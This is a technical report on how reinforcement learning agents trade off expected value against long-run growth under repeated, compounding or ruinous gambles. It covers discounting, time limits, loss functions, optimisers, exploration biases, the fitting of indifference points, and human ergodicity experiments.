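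This calculation uses the horizon the agent learns from, which may be much shorter than its working life. A robot that trains in episodes of 10 trips should take the direct route every time, since it never has more than 11 trips left. Over 100 trips in deployment, the same policy would have a 63% chance of destroying it.

Resets add to the problem because a destroyed robot is working again at the start of the next episode. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, explains that if the risk per step never falls below some positive level, the chance of surviving an endless run is zero, whereas a reset every T steps caps the chance of failure within an episode. On the direct route, the robot is destroyed in fewer than one in ten 10-trip episodes.

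In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a PPO agent to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, and gave it the time left in each episode as an input. The agent learned to throw the robot forward near the end of each episode, which gained a little distance. The robot fell, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce the agent's reward. They called this a "photo finish".

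Their remedy is to treat a time limit differently from a real ending. Q-learning and similar algorithms normally leave the value of the next state out of the update when an episode ends. Pardo and colleagues leave it out only if the environment itself ended the episode, as a fall would, and keep it if time ran out. Agents trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a software library that builds in this distinction, calling the two cases "termination" and "truncation". Its example is a racing car on course to crash just after the finish line. The crash doesn't matter to the agent if the finish terminates the episode, but if the finish only truncates it, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued.

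A low discount factor makes an agent give little weight to distant rewards, even in very long episodes. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, note that discounted agents fail to optimise behaviour over more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, a common default, that is 100 time steps, or ten direct trips. The robot's threshold per time step is about 0.9992, so an expected-value maximiser with this default would take the direct route. An experimenter could make the agent look reckless or prudent just by changing γ.

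### Average-reward reinforcement learning

Removing the discount factor altogether leads to average-reward reinforcement learning. Its objective is the gain, which Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, define for a policy as

g = lim (1/N) · E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N), as N goes to infinity

On the direct route, the expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, so dividing it by N gives a gain of zero as N grows without limit. The safe route's gain is 80 per trip. An agent that maximises gain therefore avoids destruction at any loss probability above zero, just as one that maximises growth does.

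In the coin toss it fails to do so, because it takes the expectation before the limit. The expected change in wealth per round over N rounds is 100 × ((1 + 0.05f)^N − 1)/N. This is largest at a full stake for every N, but it tends to infinity for any positive stake as N grows, so the limit cannot rank positive stakes. Taking the limit first, along a single run, ranks a quarter stake above a full stake, because the average change grows without bound at a quarter stake but tends to zero at a full stake.

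The order makes no difference for the robot because its rewards can't exceed a fixed size. When rewards are bounded in this way and every run has a long-run average, the expected value of those averages equals the gain. The coin toss has no such bound, so a few runs with extremely large rewards can dominate the expectation.

Practical algorithms often change the problem so that the loss is no longer permanent. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, observe that a walking robot that falls over and earns nothing afterwards has an average reward of zero. They therefore reset the environment after each fall and subtract a penalty from the reward. If the delivery robot were reset in the same way, its choice of route would depend on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of c per reset, the direct route would earn 89.1 − 0.01c per trip, and the safe route would be better only for c above 910. Hisaki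 and Ono adjust the penalty automatically to keep the frequency of resets within a limit.

Without resets, policy-gradient methods have another difficulty, because their networks usually give every action a positive probability. A robot that takes the direct route on one trip in a thousand will still eventually be destroyed, so its gain is zero. Only a policy that never takes the direct route has a gain of 80. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, prove that the gain changes smoothly among policies that keep every action possible, but note that it can jump when an action's probability reaches zero. The robot's gain is zero for every policy that keeps the direct route possible, so a learner can't use it to tell which way to adjust the policy. The infinite limit is also a poor guide to any realistic working life, since a robot that takes the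 direct route on one trip in a thousand has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 trips and earns about as much over them as one that never takes it.

### Ergodic rewards and ergodic decision processes

Baumann and colleagues give conditions under which the expected reward at a late step and the average reward along one run agree, a property they call asymptotic ergodicity. The conditions apply to an environment with finitely many states, a fixed policy and a reward that depends only on the current transition. The process must have a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that it eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting. It must also be aperiodic, so it can't be locked into a fixed cycle.

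The proof has two parts. If the process has one recurrent class and no fixed cycle, the state probabilities converge to the same stationary distribution from any starting point, so the expected reward converges to the average reward under that distribution. By the law of large numbers for such processes, a single long run makes each transition in the proportions implied by that distribution, so its average reward converges to the same number. The first part requires that there be no fixed cycle. If a process alternates strictly between rewards of 0 and 1, every run averages one half, but the expected reward at each step is always 0 or 1.

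Accumulating wealth breaks these conditions in one of two ways. If the state leaves out wealth, the reward depends on the past as well as on the current transition. If the state includes it, there are infinitely many states.

Whether an absorbing state breaks ergodicity depends on the definition. Baumann and colleagues list the robot's destruction among the things that break it, because a destroyed robot can't return to work. Destruction does violate the stricter definition, which requires the expected reward at every step to equal the long-run average, because the first direct trip has an expected reward of 89.1 and the long-run average is zero. But on the direct route, destruction is the only recurrent class and the process is aperiodic, so by their own theorem the rewards are asymptotically ergodic, and the expected reward and the average over time both tend to zero.

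The weaker property also fails when a loss is permanent but some runs escape it for good. Suppose the robot faces the crowd only on its first trip and, if it avoids the loss, safely earns 90 points on every later trip. The long-run average is 90 in 99% of runs and zero in the other 1%, so the expected value of 89.1 matches neither. There is no single growth rate to maximise here, and an experimenter would have to specify how to weigh the two outcomes.

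Lee and Ryu count the decision process itself as ergodic only if every policy produces a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle. The robot's problem fails this test because, under the always-safe policy, a working robot keeps working and a destroyed one stays destroyed, which makes two recurrent classes. Yu and Heidt argue that practically any real system with irrevocable decisions has this structure, called multichain. Many average-reward methods assume that the problem does not have it.

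Rewards can be ergodic when the decision process is not, as with the agent that never leaves its initial state and earns +1 per step wherever it starts. The reverse can also happen, as in the coin toss. If the state is the last face of the coin, the states form an ergodic process, because either face can follow the other. But the reward is a share of accumulated wealth, so it is not ergodic. This reward depends on past tosses, which the standard definition of a decision process does not allow. Under that definition, an ergodic process with finitely many states guarantees asymptotically ergodic rewards.

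## Setting up training and knowing what the update rule estimates

For the delivery robot, a longer horizon or a higher discount factor made an expected-value maximiser more cautious. When rewards compound, neither affects which action is best in expectation, so if agents choose more safely as M grows, the cause must be how they learn. The calculations below are this report's own, except where a source is named.

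### Why repetition leaves the optimum unchanged

In each round, the agent chooses between a safe and a risky action, and its reward is the change in wealth. The expected wealth multiplier of action a is μ(a), and μ is the larger of the two multipliers. Since the safe action never loses money, μ is at least 1. The claim is that with k rounds left and wealth W, the best expected discounted return is c(k) · W, where c(k) is nonnegative and does not depend on W.

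With no rounds left the return is zero, so c(0) = 0. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 rounds. Action a multiplies wealth by a random m, so its value with k rounds left is

E( (m − 1)W + γ · c(k−1) · mW ) = W · ( (1 + γ · c(k−1)) · μ(a) − 1 )

The factor 1 + γ · c(k−1) is at least 1, so the action with the larger expected multiplier has the larger value at every level of wealth. Choosing it gives c(k) = (1 + γ · c(k−1)) · μ − 1, which is again at least zero, so by induction the claim holds for every k. The same argument works if the reward is the level of wealth after each round, or if the only reward is final wealth and γ is above zero. Baumann and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a constant stake in the coin game.

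The proof assumes that the reward is plain wealth. An experimenter might break this assumption by capping wealth at 100 to keep the network's inputs manageable. With that cap, always taking the risky action in the published gamble (l = 0.5, w = 2, s = 1.2) with p = 0.45 and M = 20 gives an average final wealth of about 24 instead of 278, while always playing safe still gives 38. An expected-reward maximiser would have good reason to play safer in long episodes, although the cap has no effect in one-round episodes.

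The proof also assumes that nothing follows the last round. In Verbruggen and colleagues' DQN pseudocode, every update adds the discounted value of the next state, even at the end of an episode. Taken literally, the pseudocode trains the agent as though the game never ended. At their discount factor of 0.9, the safe action alone multiplies discounted wealth by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 a round, so the endless game has infinite value and the estimates have no finite value to converge to.

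### Rare wins and short memories

One possible cause, familiar from the coin game, is that an agent seldom sees the episodes that supply most of the expected value. With p = 0.45 and M = 20, the risky action ends above the safe action's 38 in about 25% of episodes, those with at least 13 wins. Episodes with at least 17 wins make up about 0.5% of the total but supply about 55% of the expected value of 278.

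Still, an agent doesn't need many episodes to find the risky action better on average. The next table gives the chance that a batch of all-risky episodes has an average final wealth above 38.

| Risky episodes averaged | Chance that their average exceeds the safe result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 100 | about 99% |

A batch of 10,000 risky episodes would contain about 49 with at least 17 wins. An agent that averaged over all 10,000 would almost certainly prefer the risky action, and at this loss probability it would typically keep preferring it until episodes were several hundred rounds long. A shortage of episodes therefore can't by itself explain a shift at M = 20 in a training run of that size.

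A short memory can explain it. With a fixed learning rate α, each update gives the new episode a weight of α and multiplies the weights of all earlier ones by 1 − α. The estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α episodes, which is 199 episodes at α = 0.01, 19 at α = 0.1 and only 1.5 at α = 0.8. Even if the agent keeps sampling the risky action for ever, the estimate for that action at α = 0.8 exceeds 38 only about 37% of the time, because each new episode reduces the weight of the old ones.

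Neural networks usually learn with an optimiser called Adam, which uses the learning rate differently. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. At the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. The division makes the step size nearly independent of the gradient's size. On the first update, every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whether the reward was 2 or 2,000.

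A rare, enormous win therefore moves each parameter by a limited amount, about 32 times the learning rate in total if its gradient is far larger than all the others. It also inflates the average of squares, which makes later corrections smaller. If the gradient was 1,000 times the ordinary size, its contribution to that average takes about 6,900 updates to fall to the size of an ordinary squared gradient. Adam thus both limits and prolongs the effect of a rare win. Which matters more depends on how often such wins occur, so an experimenter has to test it.

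Verbruggen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.8 for their DQN, with batches of two transitions. Adam's usual default is 0.001. A first update that shifts each weight of a 16-unit network by 0.8 can easily change its output by more than 0.125, the difference in expected multiplier between the two actions at p = 0.45. Such a network is unlikely to average over many episodes, however many it trains on.

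Policy-gradient methods weight each episode by its return. An episode with 20 wins ends with a wealth of 1,048,576, so it gets about 27,000 times the weight of a safe episode. Baumann and colleagues argue that their PPO agents learned risky stakes because a few very high returns among 100,000 training episodes led the agents to assign high values to risky policies. Many implementations reduce the influence of such episodes by capping the size of each gradient, and some methods for training language models do so by standardising rewards within a group of samples.

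### What the loss function estimates

A value network learns by reducing a loss, a penalty on the gap between its prediction and the target. DQNs often use the Huber loss, a compromise between squared error, which estimates a mean, and absolute error, which estimates a median. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold and linear beyond it. With the common threshold of 1, where it is also called Smooth L1, an error of 1,000 pulls on the prediction no harder than an error of 1. Some experimenters also clip the rewards themselves, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1.

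Smooth L1 and reward clipping can both hide a rare, large loss. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.98 and −1,000 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.98 − 20 = −19.02. Under Smooth L1, when a prediction q is slightly below 1, the upward pull is 0.98 × (1 − q) and the downward pull is 0.02 × 1. These balance at q = 1 − 0.02/0.98, or about 0.98. Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] gives a mean of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

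If a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, an agent with an accurate estimate of the mean reward will choose the risky action only when the probability of a loss is below about 0.05%. With clipped rewards, it will choose the risky action at probabilities up to 25%, and with Smooth L1, up to a third. Increasing the loss from 1,000 to a million would not change the last two limits.

For final wealth after 20 rounds, the same methods err towards caution.

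| Training method | Estimate for 20 risky rounds (safe: 38) | Estimate for the rare loss (safe: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 278, takes the risk | −19.02, plays safe |
| Smooth L1 | 4.03, plays safe | 0.98, takes the risk |
| Absolute error | 4, plays safe | 1, takes the risk |
| Squared error, clipped rewards | 0.79 against 1 for safe, plays safe | 0.96, takes the risk |

The direction depends on the skew of the targets. Compounded wealth has a few huge values that raise its mean far above its median, so a pull towards the median makes the risky action look worse. The same pull makes the risky action look better when a rare severe loss lowers the mean far below the median.

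Robust losses can also make agents appear to switch from maximising expected value to maximising growth. Suppose agents start with a wealth of 1, take the same action throughout an episode and learn from final wealth. The next table gives the loss probability at which they would be indifferent if they compared medians and if they trained with Smooth L1. In this gamble, p_E is 0.533 and p_T is 0.368.

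| Repetitions M | Indifference point, comparing medians | Indifference point, Smooth L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.314 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 20 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 50 | 0.371 | 0.371 |

The Smooth L1 agents match expected-value maximisation exactly at one round and come close to growth maximisation by the fifth, although their training never computes a growth rate. After one round, every error is small enough to fall in the quadratic part of the loss, so the agents learn the mean. After many rounds, nearly all errors fall in the linear part, so the agents learn something close to the median. In long episodes, the same action maximises both median wealth and the growth rate, because median wealth grows at the long-run rate. An agent that judges each action by its latest episode also tends towards the median column, since it prefers the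 risky action whenever the latest risky episode beat the safe one.

This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a DQN, which learns from one round at a time. A single risky round has only two outcomes, so the median is the more likely one. In the published gamble, Smooth L1 on one-round targets lowers the indifference point from 0.533 to 0.5 once wealth exceeds about 1.43, but no lower. Verbruggen and colleagues use Smooth L1 in their DQN, but a shift to 0.368 would need an additional cause.

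In the severe-loss gamble (l = 0.05, w = 1.1, s = 1.02), one-round targets shift the indifference point in the opposite direction, and the size of the shift depends on the unit of wealth. With a starting wealth of 1, a Smooth L1 agent is indifferent at p_E, about 0.076. The indifference point rises to about 0.14 at a starting wealth of 2, to 0.44 at 10 and to 0.5 at 100. Neither criterion depends on the unit of wealth, so training the same agent at two starting levels is a simple way to detect this problem.

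Clipping can also favour the safe action when the reward is the change in wealth per round. In the published gamble, once wealth reaches 5, a safe gain of 20% and a doubling both earn the maximum reward of 1. The risky action can then only match the safe one or do worse, so the agent should play safe at any loss probability above zero.

The choice of loss may matter less in an actor-critic method. If the actor learns from the full return minus the critic's estimate, that estimate is only a baseline. Provided the baseline does not depend on the action, bias in it makes learning noisier without changing the average direction of the policy update. Verbruggen and colleagues' actor-critic pseudocode works this way. The pseudocode uses squared error as the critic's loss, while their parameter table lists Smooth L1. This discrepancy should not change which policy is best in expectation, whereas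 the same change of loss in a DQN would alter the action values.

### Losses that never turn up

An agent can also underestimate a danger because it hasn't yet experienced it. If the risky action has a 0.02 probability of loss, an agent that plays it 30 times has a 55% chance of seeing no losses, and it needs 149 plays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An agent that currently prefers the safe action, and picks at random between the two in 5% of rounds, tries the risky one in 2.5% of rounds, so it would need about 6,000 rounds to make those 149 plays.

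People have the same difficulty. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) compares choices between gambles whose odds participants read with choices between gambles whose outcomes they sampled. One example is a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the sure loss, while most who learn by sampling take the gamble, as if they gave the rare loss less weight than its probability warrants.

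For rare events with a probability of 5% or less, choices differed between the two ways of learning by 13.3 percentage points on average. For choices between a risky and a safe option, the average gap was 18.7 points when participants could sample freely before deciding. It was 22.7 points when every draw also counted towards their payoff, the arrangement closest to reinforcement learning.

Small samples are one reason. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a side effect that affects two children in 10,000. They add that people with long experience may still rely on a few recent or memorable cases. Similarly, an agent with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent outcomes. At α = 0.1, a loss 30 plays ago has about 4% of its original weight, so at any given moment, more than half of the agents that keep taking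 a 2% risk will have estimates that barely reflect the possible loss.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) addresses the dispute over whether people give rare events too little weight or just see too few of them. With trained agents, an experimenter can settle this by supplying a sample in which losses occur at exactly their true frequency. If the agent still takes the risk, the cause is the loss function or the learning rate.

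### The hot stove effect

Bad luck early in training can have the opposite effect. An agent that suffers a loss lowers its estimate of the risky action, takes that action less often and so collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner discovers when it has overrated an action, because it keeps choosing it, but avoids an action it underrates. He extends the argument to learners that choose a disappointing action less often without abandoning it, as exploring agents do.

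The bias can be large. Suppose agents play the published gamble in one-round episodes, try each action once and then always take the one with the higher average, without exploring. At a loss probability of p = 0.45, the risky action has the higher expected multiplier, 1.325 against 1.2. But 45% of agents lose on their first risky play and never try it again, and about three quarters eventually abandon it. The agents' indifference point, where half of them abandon the risky action, is a loss probability of about 0.34. This is below the growth-rate prediction of 0.368, even though the agents compare plain averages and face no compounding.

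Exploration weakens the effect but does not necessarily remove it. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy choice in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*. An ε-greedy agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. They let ε shrink towards zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring altogether. One action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives random rewards spread symmetrically around 0, so an expected-value maximiser has no reason to prefer either. They prove that the probability of choosing the safe action nevertheless tends to one.

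The proof follows the running total of payoffs from the risky action. While the total is positive, the agent takes the risky action in nearly every round, so the total moves quickly and soon falls below zero. While it is negative, the agent takes the risky action only when exploring, so the total barely moves. The total is therefore below zero almost all the time. A symmetric random walk has a probability of only about 1/√(πn) of staying positive for n steps, which tends to zero as n grows.

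The theorem concerns actions with equal means. If one action has a higher mean, this algorithm eventually finds it, but that can take a long time. In one simulation, the bias towards a safe payoff of 0 lasted a long time even though the risky payoff, uniform between −1 and 1.2, had a mean of 0.1. In an indifference-point experiment, this bias would matter most just below p_E, where the risky action is only slightly better, and it would push the measured point towards p_T.

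With a fixed learning rate α, even endless training may not remove the bias. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated learners who chose 150 times between a sure payoff of 1 and a normally distributed payoff with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The learners chose the option that looked better more often as its apparent advantage grew, and a parameter β set the strength of this effect. They end up preferring the worse, safe option whenever α(β + 1) exceeds 2, which requires β above 19 at α = 0.1 but only above 1.5 at α = 0.8. This threshold describes behaviour after infinitely many trials, so a longer run would only bring the agents closer to that behaviour.

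According to *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), the same kind of adaptive sampling can produce risk-seeking if the risky payoffs are negatively skewed, with frequent small gains and occasional large losses, because most learners see the gains first. The learning rate helps determine whether this effect prevails.

Suppose an agent plays one-round episodes of the severe-loss gamble at p = 0.05, where expected value favours the risky action, and picks at random in 5% of rounds. At α = 0.1, a single loss lowers the risky action's estimated value from 1.1 to 0.995, below the safe action's 1.02, and the agent needs three wins to recover. Until then it tries the risky action only when exploring, about once every 40 rounds, so recovery takes about 120 rounds. It then plays the risky action for about 20 rounds before the next loss. An experimenter who stopped training at a random moment would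 have a more than four-in-five chance of finding that the agent preferred the safe action. At α = 0.01, a single loss lowers the estimate only to 1.0895, so the agent keeps choosing the risky action.

Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that action, so that payoffs from rarely chosen actions count for more. This restores risk neutrality with two actions if exploration declines slowly enough, but it failed in their simulations with three. Dividing by the full probability makes the estimates unbiased but produces agents that prefer risk. The second correction adds a bonus to actions that have been tried few times, and works for any number of actions if the bonus is large enough.

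In a simulator, a simpler remedy is to draw an outcome for both actions in every round and update both estimates. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that people, too, take more risks when they learn what the option they passed up would have paid.

### Settings to fix, vary and report

Each of these effects can move an indifference point even when the agent's intended objective stays the same. Experimenters should therefore report all the settings below and vary them one at a time.

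| Setting | What to report | Comparison that isolates its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition | Exact formula, unit of wealth, any clipping or cap | Raw against clipped rewards; starting wealth of 1 against 100 |
| Wealth or time in the state | Every input to the network | The same agent with and without each input |
| Repetitions M | Rounds per episode and total rounds | M compounding rounds against M rounds with wealth reset after each |
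| Discount factor | γ and how updates treat the last round | γ = 0 against γ close to 1, with nothing added after the last round |
| Loss function | Type and threshold | Squared error against Smooth L1 on the same recorded data |
| Optimiser | Type, batch size and any limit on gradients | Adam against plain gradient descent |
| Learning rate | Value and schedule | A fixed rate against one that shrinks as 1/n, which gives a plain average |
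| Exploration | Starting rate, decay and final rate | The agent's own choices against equal sampling of both actions |
| Episode count | Episodes, updates and number of losses seen | The indifference point after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes |

Raising M from 1 to 20 at a fixed number of episodes introduces compounding and also gives the agent 20 times as many rounds of experience, so either could cause a change in behaviour. The reset comparison separates the two by resetting wealth after every round, which removes the compounding but keeps the amount of experience the same.

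The proof about repetition also gives a baseline. The experimenter knows the probabilities in a simulated gamble, so they can replace each sampled target with its exact probability-weighted average. With squared error, raw rewards and a correct treatment of the last round, such an agent should switch from the risky action to the safe one at p_E for every M. If it doesn't, the code has a fault or the network is too crude to represent the values. Once the baseline works, the experimenter can reintroduce sampled outcomes, the agent's own exploration, Smooth L1 and Adam one at a time to see which of them moves the indifference point.

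## Reading the criterion off the trained policy

To see an indifference point move, an experimenter first has to measure it, by fitting a curve to the choices of many trained agents.

### From trained agents to a midpoint

Verbruggen and colleagues train 40 independent DQN agents at each loss probability p. They then switch exploration off, so that each agent takes the action its network rates higher, and average the agents' choices to get the share that plays safe. To these shares they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

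σ(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − p₀)))

The midpoint p₀, where the fitted share is one half, is the estimated indifference point. The experimenter compares it with p_E and p_T, which are 0.533 and 0.368 in the published gamble. A larger steepness k means the agents agree more closely, because the share rises from 10% to 90% over a width of about 4.4/k.

The experimenter should turn exploration off only for the measurement. In Verbruggen and colleagues' pseudocode, the line that sets the exploration rate to zero is inside the training loop. Taken literally, it would end exploration after the first episode and leave the agents fully exposed to the hot stove effect. Measuring a frozen copy of the network avoids this. The experimenter should also state the wealth at which the agents choose, because a network that takes wealth as an input may choose the safe option at a wealth of 1 and the risky option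 at 8.

The midpoint needs an interval across agents. One way to get it is to draw 40 agents with replacement from the 40 at each loss probability, refit the curve, repeat this 1,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the midpoints. For an evenly spaced grid that covers the whole rise of the curve, the standard error is roughly √(d/(N·k)), where d is the spacing and N is the number of agents at each point. With d = 0.02, N = 40 and k = 40, it is about 0.0035. Even five agents per point would give about 0.01, which is small compared with a diagnostic range of 0.165. Extra choices by the same agent can't replace extra agents, because an agent without exploration makes the same choice every time at a given wealth.

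A fitted sigmoid can mislead in two cases. If every agent takes the risk at p = 0.42 and every agent plays safe at 0.44, the midpoint could be anywhere in between, and the experimenter should report that range instead of a fitted value. If one agent in ten plays safe even at p = 0, training has failed for those agents. A curve that has to start at zero will change its slope to fit them, so it needs an adjustable floor and ceiling.

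### Four places the midpoint can fall

| Midpoint | First reading | What else could produce it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At p_E | Expected-value maximisation | Opposite errors that cancel | Repeat with different multipliers |
| At p_T | Growth-rate maximisation | Early bad luck; a loss function that estimates medians | Sample both actions equally; use squared error |
| Below p_T | More caution than growth requires | Early bad luck; clipped gains | Sample both actions equally; use raw rewards |
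| Above p_E | Rare losses ignored | A real preference for risk | Count the losses each agent saw; change the starting wealth |

In the severe-loss gamble, where p_E is about 0.076, a midpoint of 0.14 could come from the Smooth L1 agent with a starting wealth of 2 or from a risk-seeking agent with an isoelastic risk aversion of η = −1. Of the two, only the Smooth L1 agent's midpoint moves when the starting wealth is raised.

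Any midpoint corresponds to one value of η, so the experimenter can report both. In the published gamble, a midpoint of 0.451 corresponds to η = 0.5. This value may not describe any of the agents, even though it seems to place them halfway between the two criteria.

### When the average hides the agents

Suppose half the agents maximise expected value and half maximise growth. The share playing safe is then zero below 0.368, one half between 0.368 and 0.533, and one above 0.533. A sigmoid fitted to these shares has its midpoint near 0.45, almost exactly where a group of identical agents with η = 0.5 would switch. An experimenter who publishes only the midpoint therefore discards the information that distinguishes the two groups. In the raw shares, the mixed group stays at one half across the diagnostic range, whereas the identical agents all switch within a narrow band.

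Averages can mislead even more in the stake design. At a win probability of 0.5, a growth-rate maximiser stakes 0.375 of its wealth, the Kelly fraction. If 37.5% of agents stake everything and the rest stake nothing, their mean stake is also 0.375, although no agent has learned to stake close to that fraction.

The experimenter should compare the whole curve of learned stakes with both predictions, since a single stake may match by chance. Verbruggen and colleagues compute the mean squared error between the learned stakes and each predicted curve. The next table gives this error for some artificial policies in their gamble, at win probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

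| Policy | Error against growth | Error against expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-rate maximiser | 0 | 0.327 |
| Expected-value maximiser | 0.327 | 0 |
| Always stake half | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| All-or-nothing agents whose mean is the Kelly fraction: error of the mean curve | 0 | 0.327 |
| The same agents: average of their individual errors | 0.210 | 0.538 |

An agent that always stakes half its wealth comes close to the growth prediction even though it ignores the odds. An untrained network may well start near that stake, so the results should include the untrained agents' error as a baseline. The last two rows differ because the average individual error equals the error of the mean curve plus the variance between agents. The experimenter should therefore compute each agent's error first and then average the errors.

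Verbruggen and colleagues helpfully report median as well as mean stakes. For the all-or-nothing agents at a win probability of 0.5, the median is zero and the middle half of the agents spans the range from 0 to 1. A plot of every agent's stake would show directly how the agents split between staking nothing and staking everything. Verbruggen and colleagues also train single actor-critic agents on win probabilities drawn at random for each episode, so that one agent produces a whole curve of stakes against win probability. This is the best way to see whether individual agents follow one criterion throughout, but they found such training harder to stabilise, and it needed more episodes and longer games.

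### Growth or logarithmic utility?

Even perfect individual curves cannot show whether an agent maximises growth or expected logarithmic utility. As Collins points out in a blog post on the experiments described below, the two lead to the same choices under compounding, so testing more loss probabilities or more severe losses cannot separate them.

The additive version of the published gamble, used as a control, can distinguish a growth-rate maximiser from an agent with fixed logarithmic utility. The growth-rate maximiser should become risk-neutral and switch at 0.533, while the agent with logarithmic utility should still switch at 0.368, provided it judges each round separately at a wealth of 1.

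Additive gambles have a practical problem: wealth can fall below zero. Collins simulated 10,000 people who started with $100 and won $50 or lost $40 on each of 100 tosses. Mean final wealth was $609 and the median was $600, but 5,439 people went below zero at some point. If the experimenter ends an episode at zero, the control then includes a permanent loss, which makes an expected-value maximiser more cautious too. If wealth can go negative, the prediction for an expected-value maximiser stays at 0.533.

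The control also can't distinguish a growth-rate maximiser from an agent that compares the median final wealth of 20 safe rounds with that of 20 risky ones. Such an agent switches at about 0.377 under compounding and 0.525 under additive dynamics, because sums are far less skewed than products. Only the earlier check, training with squared error, would reveal the difference.

### The control applied to people

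Psychologists and economists have tried this control on people. In Meder and colleagues' experiment, 18 participants began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They then saw nine abstract images 37 times each, and every viewing changed their wealth. On the additive day, an image added or removed up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, it multiplied their wealth by a factor between about 0.5 and 2. Participants then chose between gambles, each of which had two images as equally likely outcomes. They did not see the results, and at the end of the day the researchers applied the outcomes of ten randomly selected gambles to their wealth.

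Meder and colleagues estimated risk aversion (η) separately for each day. The most likely value was 0.15 under additive dynamics and 1.15 under multiplicative dynamics. Growth maximisation predicts 0 and 1 respectively. Within participants, η was on average 1.001 higher under multiplicative dynamics (95% credible interval 0.829 to 1.172). Every participant's pair of values was closer to the growth prediction than to any constant level of risk aversion. An agent with these values would switch at about 0.51 in the additive version of the published gamble and 0.34 in the compounding version.

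The additive result is less certain. The estimate of 0.15 depends on the assumed form of the utility function, and the 25 choices where linear and logarithmic utility predict different options did not clearly favour either on the additive day.

The image sequences participants saw while learning may also have affected their choices. Meder and colleagues discarded any sequence that took wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner. In Collins's simulations, 90% of additive sequences broke the lower limit, and 92% of multiplicative sequences broke the upper one. Participants therefore didn't see additive gambling ruin them or multiplicative gambling make them very rich, which could have made them bolder on the additive day and more cautious on the multiplicative day. Meder and colleagues reply that the filtering made the wealth paths on the two days more alike, and that the gambles came from a different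 process.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment without those limits on the learning phase. They preregistered the design and analysed 58 participants, each of whom made 160 choices under each dynamic. Wealth stayed on the screen and changed after every choice. The group estimate of η was 0.10 under additive dynamics (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics (0.66 to 1.46). The filtered learning sequences are therefore unlikely to have caused the shift.

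All 58 participants became more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics, but this is partly because Skjold and colleagues used partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The group intervals are therefore better evidence. Individuals still differed, and those who were more cautious under one dynamic tended to be more cautious under the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The replication isn't fully independent, because Oliver Hulme co-wrote both studies.

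Skjold and colleagues simulated decision-makers with known values of η between −0.5 and 1.5 and confirmed that their analysis recovered those values from 160 choices. Before collecting data from trained agents, an experimenter can do a similar check by running artificial expected-value maximisers, growth-rate maximisers and mixtures of the two through the same grid and curve fit. If the fit can't distinguish these artificial agents, it can't show which criterion a trained network follows.

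### A weaker result from Brussels

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) gave 81 economics students pairs of bets with equal expected values but different variances, instead of fitting a utility function. An expected-value maximiser is indifferent between such bets under both additive and multiplicative dynamics. A growth-rate maximiser is indifferent under additive dynamics but always picks the safer bet under multiplicative dynamics. About half the students saw a clock counting up beside each pair, which was meant to encourage intuitive choices but imposed no deadline.

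| Group | Safer bet chosen, additive | Safer bet chosen, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| No clock | 59.4% | 54.6% |

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues emphasise the highly significant gap of seven percentage points that they report between the groups under multiplicative dynamics (P = 0.00007). They conclude that intuitive decision-makers lean towards growth. *The Brussels experiment*, the lead author's own account, describes the students without a clock as close to indifferent, as an expected-wealth maximiser would be.

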